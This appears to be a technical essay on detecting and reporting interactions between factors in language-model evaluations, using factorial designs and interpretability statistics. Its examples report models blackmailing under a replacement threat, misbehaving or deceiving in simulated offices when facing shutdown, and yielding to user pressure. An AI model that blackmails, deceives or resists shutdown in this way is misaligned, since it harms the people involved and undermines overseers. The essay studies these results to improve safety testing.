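The main effect is the average of two differences in rates, and the interaction contrast is the first difference minus the second. Both use the same four rates, but the contrast is not halved, so its standard error is exactly twice as large. With 100 runs per cell and rates near 50%, the standard errors are 5 percentage points for the main effect and 10 for the contrast.

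Measuring the contrast as precisely as the main effect therefore takes four times as many runs. If the contrast is also half as large as the main effect, distinguishing it from zero equally clearly takes 16 times as many.

*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of methods for medical trials, states that factorial designs estimate main effects and interactions with equal precision. The precision is equal only because the review codes each factor as −1 or +1, which in effect halves the interaction contrast before comparing it with the main effect. This halves the standard error too, so a given interaction is no easier to detect.

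An interaction is as easy to detect as a main effect when its contrast is twice the size of that effect. This is the case under pure gating, where the behaviour needs both factors. The gating example in the earlier table of invented rates has a contrast of 58 points and main effects of 29 points each, so a test large enough to detect either main effect would also detect the interaction. The 16-fold penalty applies to small interactions, which do the least harm if a tester misses them.

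*Propensity Inference* has enough data to reveal large interactions, with an average of about 2,500 runs for each combination of model and environment. For two two-valued factors and a misbehaviour rate of 20%, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so an interaction of 15 points would be easy to detect.

The runs weren't spread evenly, though, and there are many possible interactions to test. Twelve factors make 66 pairs, and testing each pair for 23 models in 11 environments gives 16,698 contrasts. More than 800 of these would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone. Anyone who searches the published transcripts for interactions should name a few pairs in advance or use a much stricter threshold.

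### Averages and forecasts

Interactions that average out across set-ups can still matter for predicting a single one. A policymaker who wants to know whether threats generally make models misbehave more can use the average. But a company about to deploy one model with one prompt needs a forecast for that set-up, where interactions don't average out.

In the study, adding irrelevant text increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on it in Google's.

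The effect of a goal conflict differed between environments. It was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models, mostly because of one environment in which an employee asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always did as the employee asked when there was no goal conflict, but often held back and asked for clarification when there was one, which may be reasonable. When the researchers excluded this environment and three others where the behaviour might be well-intentioned, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

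The effects of goals and goal conflicts were much more consistent in direction than in size. Of the clear effects within single combinations of model and environment, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a goal conflict won't improve a model's behaviour, but can't infer the size of the effect from the pooled figure.

Pooling results can also hide differences in the direction of an effect. Gringras found that the map-reduce scaffold lowered safety scores by 7.3 points when results were pooled over all models and benchmarks. That figure poorly predicts the results on the sycophancy questions, where, as noted earlier, Opus's score fell by far more and Llama's rose.

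### Effects that nearly add up

The third reason, that interactions are smaller than main effects, holds in several tests. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) asked eight models 1,886 questions in English and Chinese about implied meanings, such as irony and indirect requests, using three wordings of each prompt. When the prompt asked only for an answer, average accuracy differed by only 0.26 points between wordings. Across all prompts, wording had no detectable interaction with language or with where the developer was based.

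These changes were slight, such as replacing "You will read short stories" with "Here is a short story". When the prompts also asked the model to reason first, the three versions differed more in content, and the spread in accuracy grew to about 1.6 points.

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, made much bigger changes. Their system prompt told the model to put either truth or the user's satisfaction first, and the user's message could contain any combination of four kinds of pressure, which gives 32 prompts. The experimenters measured how often six models gave in to a wrong answer suggested by the user.

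For three open-weight Qwen3 models, the effects of the system prompt and the pressure were nearly additive in log-odds. One kind of pressure, "reality denial", is an instruction to accept the user's description of reality. The published coefficients imply that it multiplied Qwen3-32B's odds of giving in by 3.3 under the truth-first prompt and by 3.8 under the user-first prompt.

The effects on accuracy were less additive. Reality denial cut Qwen3-14B's odds of answering correctly by about 27% under the truth-first prompt and by about 80% under the other prompt. An and colleagues also omitted interactions between the four kinds of pressure from their statistical model, although their 32 prompts were enough to estimate them.

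The effects of changes to a model's training can also nearly add up. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with different combinations of five published improvements and measured each model's loss, its error in predicting the next piece of text. The best improvement lowered the loss by 0.098. An optimiser called Muon lowered it by 0.051, and replacing most of the attention layers with another mechanism lowered it by 0.037. The largest interaction was only 0.012, and it reappeared when Sengupta repeated the runs.

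That number understates the interaction for anyone choosing between these improvements. By Sengupta's definition, an interaction of 0.012 means that one change alters the other's benefit by 0.024. Muon's benefit was therefore about 0.063 with ordinary attention layers and 0.038 with the replacement. The replacement's benefit fell by half, from 0.049 without Muon to 0.024 with it. The experiment covered only 16 of the 32 combinations, so these figures assume that three-way interactions are negligible.

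### Eight interactions that share a baseline

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, report larger interactions between parts of a prompt. They gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of three output formats (free-form, JSON and XML), three personas and three levels of urgency. In eight of these combinations, the prompt specified a format, a persona and some urgency. For each of the eight, they added the three separate effects to the baseline score and compared the sum with the actual score.

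GPT-4o-mini scored below the sum in all eight conditions, by 7.6 points on average. The largest gap was 12.2 points, for JSON with an expert persona and moderate urgency, where the sum was 85.4% and the actual score was 73.2%. GPT-4o scored below the sum by 4.2 points on average. The two GPT-4.1 models scored above it, by 1.3 and 1.7 points.

The result for GPT-4o-mini depends heavily on one measurement. If Y_0 is the baseline score, Y_f, Y_p and Y_u are the scores with only a format, persona or urgency, and Y_fpu is the score with all three, the interaction is

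Y_fpu − Y_f − Y_p − Y_u + 2Y_0.

All eight interactions are calculated from the same baseline score, which counts twice in each. That score was 73.8%, from one answer to each of 164 problems. If GPT-4o-mini had solved six more problems at baseline, the average shortfall would have almost disappeared. Trivial changes to the baseline prompt could plausibly make that much difference.

Jadhav and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't use the baseline. Adding the expert persona and moderate urgency to the JSON prompt lowered the score from 79.3% to 73.2%, even though the separate effects suggested a gain. This is only weak evidence (p = 0.076). They could easily have checked the main result by running several neutral versions of the baseline prompt.

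### Reversals

Large interactions are more likely when one factor changes the direction of another's effect, when a behaviour needs two conditions together, and when rates start near 0% or 100%. In one example of a reversal, pressure from reality denial had no clear average effect on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in to a wrong answer. But the coefficients from An and colleagues imply that it multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 under the truth-first prompt and by about 0.4 under the user-first prompt. For Qwen3-Max, the figures are about 5.1 and 0.5.

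A tester who used only the truth-first prompt would conclude that the sentence makes these models more likely to give in, while one who used only the user-first prompt would conclude that it makes them less likely to. This disagreement would remain under any increasing rescaling of the rates.

On the benchmark where rewording hardly mattered, Cao and colleagues found that switching from English to Chinese lowered accuracy from 66% to 56% for models from English-speaking developers, but raised it from 67% to 71% for models from Chinese developers. The interaction contrast is 13 points, while overall accuracy fell by only 3 points. The comparison includes only four models of each kind, so it can't show whether the language of the training data is the cause.

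Reversals also occur between individual words. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked different combinations of words in multiple-choice questions and split the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from groups of words. This is a version of the anchored decomposition, with every word masked at the reference point. Most groups contributed almost nothing, and the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the model's output closely.

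However, many of the large contributions were unstable. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, a small change to the surrounding template moved the contribution of the group "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" from +0.52 to −0.06. When a template change altered the model's answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. A question with most of its words masked is very unlike a normal prompt, so these results are weak evidence about interactions between whole sentences or tools.

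### Gating in the blackmail test

Gemma 3 12B's four blackmail rates were 0%, 0%, 1% and 28%, so the interaction is larger than either main effect. The interaction contrast is 27 points, with a standard error of about 4.6. The main effects are 14.5 points for the threat and 13.5 for the conflict, each with a standard error of about 2.3. The 400 runs were more than enough to detect all three effects.

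The same data may contain no interaction in log-odds. The earlier invented example, where each factor multiplied the odds by 20, had rates of 0.1%, 2%, 2% and 29%. In 100 runs per cell, these rates would produce about 0, 2, 2 and 29 cases on average, close to Gemma's results. Rates of 0.03%, 1%, 1% and 28% are also additive in log-odds and fit even better. But Gemma's true rates could equally be 0.5%, 0.5%, 1% and 28%. An additive model would then predict only 1% with both factors present, so the interaction would be very large in log-odds too.

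Most of the uncertainty is in the conditions with hardly any blackmail, so running the combined condition more often wouldn't settle the question. If each factor alone gives a rate of 1%, additivity requires a rate of about 0.03% with neither factor. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 10,000 runs with no blackmail.

A tester who uses log-odds still has to test the combined condition. Suppose each factor alone gives a rate of 2%. A model that adds effects in log-odds predicts 29% with both factors if the baseline is 0.1%, but 8% if the baseline is 0.5%. A test with 100 runs can't distinguish between those baselines. The 27-point interaction is real whichever scale is right.

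*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports that Gemma's written reasoning mentioned using the affair as leverage in 90% of replies with only the goal conflict, and in 95% with both the goal conflict and the threat. The threat therefore seems to affect mainly whether the model acts on an idea it already has. The experimenters counted these mentions by searching for keywords, so the percentages are approximate.

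### Rates near 0% or 100%

When a rate is close to its limit, effects that are additive on one scale can be far from additive on another. OpenAI's o3-mini is an extreme case in the programming experiment, scoring 59.8% with the plain prompt and between 77% and 92% with every prompt that specified a format, a persona or some urgency. Each of these alone added 20 to 30 points, so their sum would predict a score above 100%. Jadhav and colleagues left o3-mini out of their interaction analysis because of this ceiling. For a developer, the interaction is still large in percentage points, because one addition to the prompt brings most of the improvement and further additions bring little.

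Low baselines have a similar effect in tests of misbehaviour. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed ten models in 35 simulated office scenarios. Each scenario contained a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to deceive someone. Other versions left out the threat, the opportunity or both. The table shows the misbehaviour rates for five models. The last two columns are predictions for scenarios with both the threat and the opportunity, calculated from the other three rates.

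| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Both | Prediction, adding points | Prediction, adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 62.1% | 69% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 14.1% | 35.1% | 54.6% | 49% | 93% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 36.3% | 39% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 33.1% | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 14.3% | 20% | 51% |

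Adding the two factors' effects in percentage points predicts the actual rates to within about 9 points. Adding them in log-odds overestimates every rate, by 26 to 42 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, each factor alone multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by more than 170, but the second factor has a much smaller effect once the first is present. An additive model in log-odds, like the one in *Propensity Inference*, would therefore fit these averages badly without an interaction term.

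However, the rates are averages over 35 scenarios, so the factors may not interact in log-odds within any single one. Suppose a model never misbehaves in half of the scenarios. In the other half, it misbehaves 1% of the time with neither factor, and each factor multiplies the odds by 200, with no interaction in log-odds. The rate in those scenarios is then 67% with either factor alone and 99.8% with both. Averaged over all the scenarios, the rates are 0.5% with neither factor, 33% with either alone and 50% with both, but adding log-odds would predict 98% with both.

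Järviniemi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a separate baseline for each combination of model and environment. The four rates for each *AM-Bench* scenario would show how much of the apparent interaction comes from averaging over scenarios.

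## Displays and test designs that show joint behaviour

Publishing the four rates for each *AM-Bench* scenario would take no new runs, because the experimenters have already tested every version. Most other ways of showing joint behaviour need measurements at extra settings, from a handful to many thousands.

### Several lines on one plot

The display that needs the fewest measurements plots the same slice at several sets of reference values on one pair of axes. Suppose a tester measures misbehaviour at five stated audit probabilities, in a plain prompt and in the system prompts of two real products. This takes 15 settings instead of five. If the three lines are parallel apart from noise, the audit sentence has the same effect in all three prompts. If they aren't, the audit sentence interacts with something that differs between the prompts, but the plot can't show what, because the prompts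 of two products differ in many ways.

The lines in an interaction plot differ only in the value of one other factor, so any real difference in their slopes comes from that factor. For example, the answer lengths in the English and Norwegian test would form two lines that cross.

Error bars on individual points don't reliably show whether two lines are parallel, because the difference between two effects is noisier than any single point. It helps to print that difference next to the plot with its own interval.

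Heat maps suit pairs of graded factors, such as steering strength and the stated probability of an audit. Each factor has an axis, and colour shows the output. A five-by-five heat map contains the same 25 averages as an interaction plot with five lines, but makes it easier to spot a threshold or a corner where most of the misbehaviour occurs.

Readers will find it hard to judge from colours whether effects add up. If f = a + b, the colour changes along both axes, which a reader could easily mistake for an interaction. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) suggests subtracting the two one-variable curves from the partial dependence surface. The result is a single colour if the two inputs don't interact.

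Heat maps for every pair of factors take a lot of runs. With ten factors of five values each, the 45 heat maps need 761 settings if the other factors stay at one set of reference values, compared with 41 for the ten slices.

### A heat map is also a slice

A two-variable display still holds every other factor fixed, so it has the same weakness as a one-variable slice. For example, if f = a + b + abc, the heat map of a and b shows no interaction at c = 0. At c = 1, raising both a and b by one unit adds 1 more than the sum of their separate effects, and at c = −1 it adds 1 less. Each heat map is correct, but a reader who sees only one of them can't infer the other two.

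Hurley and colleagues found a three-way interaction like this in a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Their heat maps show predicted rentals by temperature and humidity for weekends with good weather. In spring 2011, predicted rentals depended mostly on temperature and hardly at all on humidity. In spring 2012 they were higher, especially on warm days, and in autumn 2012 high humidity clearly reduced them. A partial dependence heat map averages over seasons and years, so it can't show that the joint effect changed.

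In the blackmail results, each model's two-by-two table is likewise a two-variable slice with the model held fixed. The interaction contrast was 27 points for Gemma 3 12B but only 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. A tester can draw a row of heat maps, one for each value of a third factor, but a fourth factor stays fixed in all of them.

### Tools for choosing slices

With many inputs, it is hard to know which slices are worth looking at. Hurley and colleagues' program condvis2 lets an analyst change the reference values by clicking on plots of the other inputs, and redraws the slice immediately.

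The program also marks how many real cases lie near the slice. It measures the distance d from each case to the reference values, ignoring the plotted input, and gives the case a similarity score of

s = max(0, 1 − d/σ),

where σ is a threshold that the analyst chooses. Cases exactly at the reference values appear in full colour, more distant ones fade, and those further away than σ disappear. When Hurley and colleagues set humidity to 90% and wind speed to 10 km per hour in the bicycle example, only one faint point remained, so almost no data supported the curve there.

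When there are many inputs, clicking at random mostly leads to regions with no data, so condvis2 also offers tours, automatic sequences of reference values. Some tours use the centres of clusters of similar cases. Others use cases that the model predicts badly, or cases where two models' predictions differ most. In a test on decathlon results with 15 variables, slices through cluster centres had an average of 23 cases nearby, compared with 8 for slices through randomly chosen cases. A tour of 30 cluster centres passed near more than a quarter of the cases, which is a high share for 15 variables, but it missed most of the cases.

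If an analyst hides some inputs to keep the screen manageable, those inputs stay at their initial values throughout the tour, so hiding the wrong one can distort every slice. With a language model, each new slice also needs new runs. The tester can explore stored results, or fit a statistical model to them and explore that, but the fitted model may be wrong about combinations that nobody has tested. Even so, a tour of the deployments where two versions of a language model differ most would be a sensible way to decide where to do more runs.

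*VINE* (Britton, 2019) starts from ICE curves instead. It groups curves with similar slopes and draws one average curve per group. It then looks for the single yes-or-no condition that best separates each group from the other cases, and merges groups whose conditions are nearly the same. In another model of bicycle rentals, the overall curve for the hour of the day peaked at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE produced a separate curve for weekends and holidays, when rentals rose more gradually, and the analyst didn't have to suspect beforehand that working days mattered.

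Clustering can also produce groups that mean very little. One of Britton's groups combined spring with the months from July to December, an impossible combination that came from changing the month while leaving the season fixed. With language models, noise alone can produce groups, so a tester should check that a group's curve keeps its shape in fresh runs before interpreting the group.

### Numbers that detect interaction

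A tester who already has ICE curves can check for interactions without running the model again. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) calculate the standard deviation of the heights along each ICE curve, which measures how much the input moves the output in that case. They then compare the average of these standard deviations with the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve.

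For f = ab, with a and b each equally often +1 or −1, every ICE curve for a has a standard deviation of 1, while the partial dependence curve is flat and has a standard deviation of 0. This gap shows that opposite effects of a cancel in the average. If b only magnifies the effect of a without reversing it, there is no gap, but the standard deviations differ from one ICE curve to another. Palar and colleagues also report this variation. A tester needs both comparisons, because the ICE curves in the cancellation example all have the same standard deviation.

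These numbers show that an input interacts with something. To measure the interaction between a particular pair, Friedman and Popescu introduced the H-statistic in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). Let F_j and F_k be the partial dependence curves for inputs j and k, and let F_jk be the partial dependence surface for both together, each shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

H²_jk = Σ [F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / Σ F_jk²,

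where both sums run over the cases in the data. H² is the share of the variance of the pair's joint effect that the two separate curves don't explain. It is 0 if the inputs don't interact, and 1 if the joint effect consists entirely of interaction.

Suppose f = a + b + ab, where a and b are independent and equally often +1 or −1. Both inputs average zero, so F_a = a and F_b = b. The surface F_ab is f itself, so subtracting F_a and F_b leaves a remainder of ab.

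| a | b | F_ab | F_a + F_b | Remainder | Remainder squared | F_ab squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns add up to 4 and 12, so H² = 4/12, or one third.

This function outputs 3 when both inputs are +1, and −1 in every other case, so it is pure gating. A behaviour that needs both factors therefore has an H² of only one third when each factor is present half the time. Gemma's blackmail rates give 0.32, so someone who treated values below 0.5 as weak would dismiss the interaction in that test. The invented rates used earlier to illustrate a sign reversal give 0.90.

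The H-statistic can also be large when the total effect is tiny. If f = 0.001ab, H² is 1, although the two inputs together barely change the output. Friedman and Popescu pointed this out and suggested dividing by the variance of the model's whole output when only influential interactions matter. Inglis and colleagues skip the division and take the square root of the average squared remainder, which is in the units of the output. In a two-by-two test with equal weights, that value is a quarter of the size of the interaction contrast.

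Inglis and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data in which only one pair of inputs interacted and five of the ten inputs had no effect. The standard H-statistic detected the real interaction but also gave high scores to many pairs of useless inputs. Most of these false high scores disappeared without the division. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a similar simulation in which H was higher for two pairs of useless inputs than for the pair that interacted.

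Sampling noise creates the same problem in tests of language models. In a two-by-two test where neither factor has any effect, noise contributes equally to the two main effects and the interaction, so H² averages one third, the same value as for pure gating. To address this, Friedman and Popescu generate artificial data from a model without interactions, recalculate H many times and check whether the real value is unusually large by comparison. For a two-by-two test, a confidence interval for the interaction contrast is a simpler way to make the same check.

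Correlated inputs can also inflate H. In data on American colleges, Inglis and colleagues found high H scores for pairs among applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates, but the heat maps showed little sign of interaction. They concluded that the scores were probably spurious. This is less of a concern when the tester sets each factor independently.

### Regions where the curves are nearly parallel

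After detecting an interaction, a tester usually wants to know where the effect changes. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which divides the cases into regions so that the ICE curves within each region are as close to parallel as possible. Each region gets its own average curve. GADGET considers only groups that a simple condition can describe, such as X_3 ≤ 0, whereas VINE groups the curves first and then searches for a description.

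One of their examples uses the function

Y = 3X_1 + X_3 if X_3 > 0, and Y = −3X_1 + X_3 otherwise,

plus noise. To follow a split by hand, take four invented cases and ignore the noise. Calculate each ICE curve for X_1 at −1, 0 and 1, then subtract the curve's own mean so that only its shape remains.

| Case | X_2 | X_3 | Centred curve at X_1 = −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.8 | 3, 0, −3 |
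| B | 0.5 | −0.2 | 3, 0, −3 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.4 | −3, 0, 3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | −3, 0, 3 |

The average of the four curves is zero everywhere. The squared distances from it sum to 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 for each curve, or 72 in total. GADGET tries every possible split and recalculates this total, measuring each curve against the average of its own region.

Splitting at X_2 = 0 puts one falling and one rising curve in each region, so the total stays at 72. Splitting at X_3 = 0 puts A and B in one region and C and D in the other. The curves within each region are identical, so the total drops to 0 and GADGET chooses this split.

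When Herbinger and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 data points from this function, GADGET split the cases at X_3 = −0.003, very close to the true boundary. That one split removed 98.6% of the variation in shape among the ICE curves for X_1.

In the hand calculation, separating any one case from the other three lowers the total from 72 to 48, but only because a curve on its own can't differ from its region's average. With enough candidate inputs and few cases, some split will always look useful. A tester should therefore require a minimum number of cases per region and check the chosen split on new cases. GADGET also can't find a condition nobody recorded, such as the tone of a prompt.

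### Changing one factor at a time, from one start or many

Displays and statistics can use only the combinations that somebody has run. The table compares how many combinations some common designs need when each factor has two values.

| Design | 5 factors | 10 factors | Interactions it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 6 | 11 | None |
| Morris screening, ten starting points | 60 | 110 | Which factors interact, but not with which others |
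| Fraction that separates all pairs | 16 | 128 | Pairs, if interactions among three or more factors are small |
| Full factorial | 32 | 1,024 | All |

Changing one factor at a time is reasonable when the tester can run only a few settings, the effects are large compared with the noise, and there is good reason to expect the effects to nearly add up. It also suits a developer trying to improve one particular product, who can stop as soon as a change solves the problem. If one component makes an agent crash, the tester loses only one setting, whereas a factorial design would lose the half of its settings that include that component.

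Morris screening repeats one-at-a-time changes from many starting points. The tester picks a random combination of factor values and changes one factor at a time, keeping each change, until every factor has changed once, then starts again from another random combination. Each step gives an "elementary effect", the change in output from changing one factor. With p factors and r starting points, this takes r(p + 1) settings, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes in a review of methods for checking simulations.

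For each factor, the tester calculates the average elementary effect, the average absolute effect, and the standard deviation of the effects. In Gemma's blackmail test, the elementary effect of the threat is 1 point when the conflict is absent and 28 points when it is present. If half the paths change the threat with the conflict present, the average is 14.5 points and the standard deviation is about 13.5. The average absolute effect is useful when a factor raises the output from some starting points and lowers it from others.

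*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) plots the average of each input's effects against their standard deviation, so that inputs with little influence stay near the origin and those with varying effects stand out. It applies the method to a model of material strength using only 44 evaluations.

If a factor has two values, a high standard deviation in its elementary effects can come only from interactions or noise. If the factor is graded, a curved response can also cause it. Noise is considerable in language models. With 100 runs per setting and rates near 50%, chance alone gives the elementary effects a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

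Morris screening doesn't identify which other input a factor interacts with or measure the interaction's size precisely, so modellers often use it as a first step. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025), which simulates how the body makes blood cells, describes screening many inputs first and then studying the influential ones with a method that needs far more runs. With only five factors, Morris screening from ten starting points takes more settings than a full factorial, so it makes sense only for longer lists of factors.

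### Running half of the combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination of factor values. A fractional factorial design tests a balanced subset of them, which takes fewer runs but causes aliasing, meaning that some effects can't be told apart.

Sengupta's experiment on small language models is a good example. It tested five changes, each of them on or off:

- G, a gate on the output of the attention layers
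- M, the Muon optimiser
- S, extra normalisation
- E, "expert" layers that send each token through a few of many small sub-networks
- H, the hybrid that replaces most of the attention layers.

Sengupta ran the 16 combinations with one, three or five of the five changes switched on. With on written as +1 and off as −1, the five values in each of these combinations multiply to +1.

In each of these combinations, G × M equals S × E × H. An analyst estimates the interaction between G and M by comparing the average loss where G × M is +1 with the average where it is −1. Estimating the three-way interaction among S, E and H requires the same comparison, so the design gives one number for the sum of the two interactions. Likewise, the interaction between M and H is aliased with the one among G, S and E, and the main effect of G is aliased with the four-way interaction of the other changes.

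The estimate for M and H was +0.0122. This could be an interaction of 0.012 between M and H with nothing from the other three, or 0.030 from M and H and −0.018 from the other three combined. Experimenters usually prefer the simpler explanation, because interactions among three or more factors tend to be small, but the data can't confirm it.

Sengupta ran every combination with two random seeds, which gave 0.0106 and 0.0139 for this contrast. The repeat shows that the effect isn't just noise, but it can't separate the two aliased interactions, because both seeds used the same 16 combinations. In the other 16, M × H has the opposite sign from G × S × E, so running them would give the difference between the two interactions instead of their sum. Averaging the sum and the difference would give M × H alone.

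The repeats also gave a much better estimate of the noise. With a single seed, Sengupta had to infer the noise from the spread of the effects, which implied a standard deviation of about 0.020 per run. The repeated runs gave 0.0036. Only E, M and H had clear effects under the first estimate, but S and several of the interactions also did under the second.

The largest gains mostly combined, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 with both seeds. Adding only the gate to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019, as much as extra normalisation did on average, but the gate made no clear difference when averaged over the 16 combinations. A developer who had tested the gate only by itself would therefore have expected a gain that mostly disappears when combined with the other changes. The results don't show which change cancels the benefit, or whether removing the gate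 from the five-change model would help, because the half that Sengupta ran contains no model with four changes.

The smaller the fraction of combinations tested, the more important the effects that get mixed up. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* tested four components of a coding agent, labelled R, S, X and M, in eight of the 16 combinations. This design keeps the main effects separate from two-way interactions, but the two-way interactions are aliased with one another. If R and S helped only together, for example, the results would show an interaction but not whether it was between R and S or between X and M.

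An analyst can decide in advance which of two aliased effects to credit. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* describes an experiment on feedback to clinicians that used 32 of the 64 possible combinations of six changes. The three-way interactions were aliased in pairs, so the analysts specified beforehand which half of them to include. Deciding beforehand prevents analysts from picking the more attractive explanation after seeing the results, but the choice may still be wrong.

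### Running all the combinations, or a random sample

A full factorial has no aliasing, and it estimates main effects more precisely than a one-at-a-time test with the same number of runs, because every run contributes to the estimate of every effect. Suppose a tester has 640 runs for five two-level factors. With 20 runs for each of the 32 combinations, every main effect compares 320 runs with 320 others, and its standard error is about 4 points for rates near 50%. Dividing the same runs equally among the six settings of a one-at-a-time test gives a standard error of about 7 points.

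*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in an agent scaffold, using an 8-billion-parameter model and a question-answering benchmark. A formula with only main effects explained 92% of the variation in the 32 average scores. When the experimenters left out each combination in turn and predicted it from the rest, this formula had an R² of 0.87. Adding all ten pairwise interactions improved the fit slightly but lowered the R² for the left-out combinations to 0.75. The effects were therefore mostly additive. One or two interactions could still be real, because adding them together with eight or nine useless terms would also make the predictions worse.

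Testing every combination doesn't guarantee that the analysis separates the interactions. Jadhav and colleagues include the interactions between pairs in what they call the three-way interaction between format, persona and urgency. The three-way interaction alone is how much the interaction between format and persona changes when the prompt adds urgency, which they could have calculated from their data.

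When there are too many combinations to run, a tester can choose each factor's value at random for every run, as the UK AI Security Institute did with 12 factors. No two effects are exactly aliased in a large enough random sample, factors can have any number of values, and the tester can stop at any time. An analyst can then estimate the interaction between any pair of factors. But a random sample contains few examples of any particular combination. If a behaviour needs five two-valued factors to be present together, only about one run in 32 will include all five.

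Independent random draws, like ordinary factorials, tend to put many components in the same prompt. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, point out that long prompts can make models reason worse, so a tester may want to fix the number of components in each prompt. They design tests in which every component appears about equally often, and so does every pair. For example, 15 components in groups of three give 455 possible prompts, but 35 well-chosen ones can include each of the 105 pairs exactly once and each component seven times.

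These designs are mainly for finding the components that matter most. Because every prompt has the same number of components, the results show how the components compare with one another, but not whether adding any of them is better than adding none. If a pair appears in only one prompt, its interaction can't be separated from the effects of the third component in that prompt.

### What to report beside a slice

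Any report that includes a slice should state the **reference values** in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For a language model, these include the exact prompt, model version, tools, sampling settings and grader. The report should also name the **scale** on which it compares effects, and give the number of runs and the number of times the behaviour occurred at each point, so that readers can convert the results to another scale.

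The report of a slice should give the number of reference set-ups tried, including any that weren't plotted, and explain how the tester chose the one shown. A steep slice from the only set-up tested is stronger evidence than the steepest of 20. If the tester tried several, a small table of the effect at each one takes little space.

The report should include at least one check for interaction. Changing all the factors at once and comparing the result with the prediction from adding the separate effects to the baseline rate is a very noisy check. With ten factors, the prediction subtracts the baseline rate nine times, which multiplies any error in it by nine. With 100 runs per setting and rates near 50%, the difference between the actual and predicted rates has a standard error of about 48 percentage points.

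A better check is to measure the two ends of the slice again at a second, very different set of reference values. This needs only two more settings, and the resulting interaction contrast has a standard error of 10 points. That is still large, so the tester should report the contrast with its interval instead of just saying they found no interaction.

For Gemma 3 12B, a short note beside the slice for the threat of replacement could read: "Blackmail rose from 0 to 1 in 100 runs. The reference setting had no goal conflict and a temperature of 1.0, and GPT-4o classified the replies. We tried one other reference setting, with a goal conflict, and blackmail rose from 0 to 28 in 100 runs. The interaction contrast is +27 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 36."
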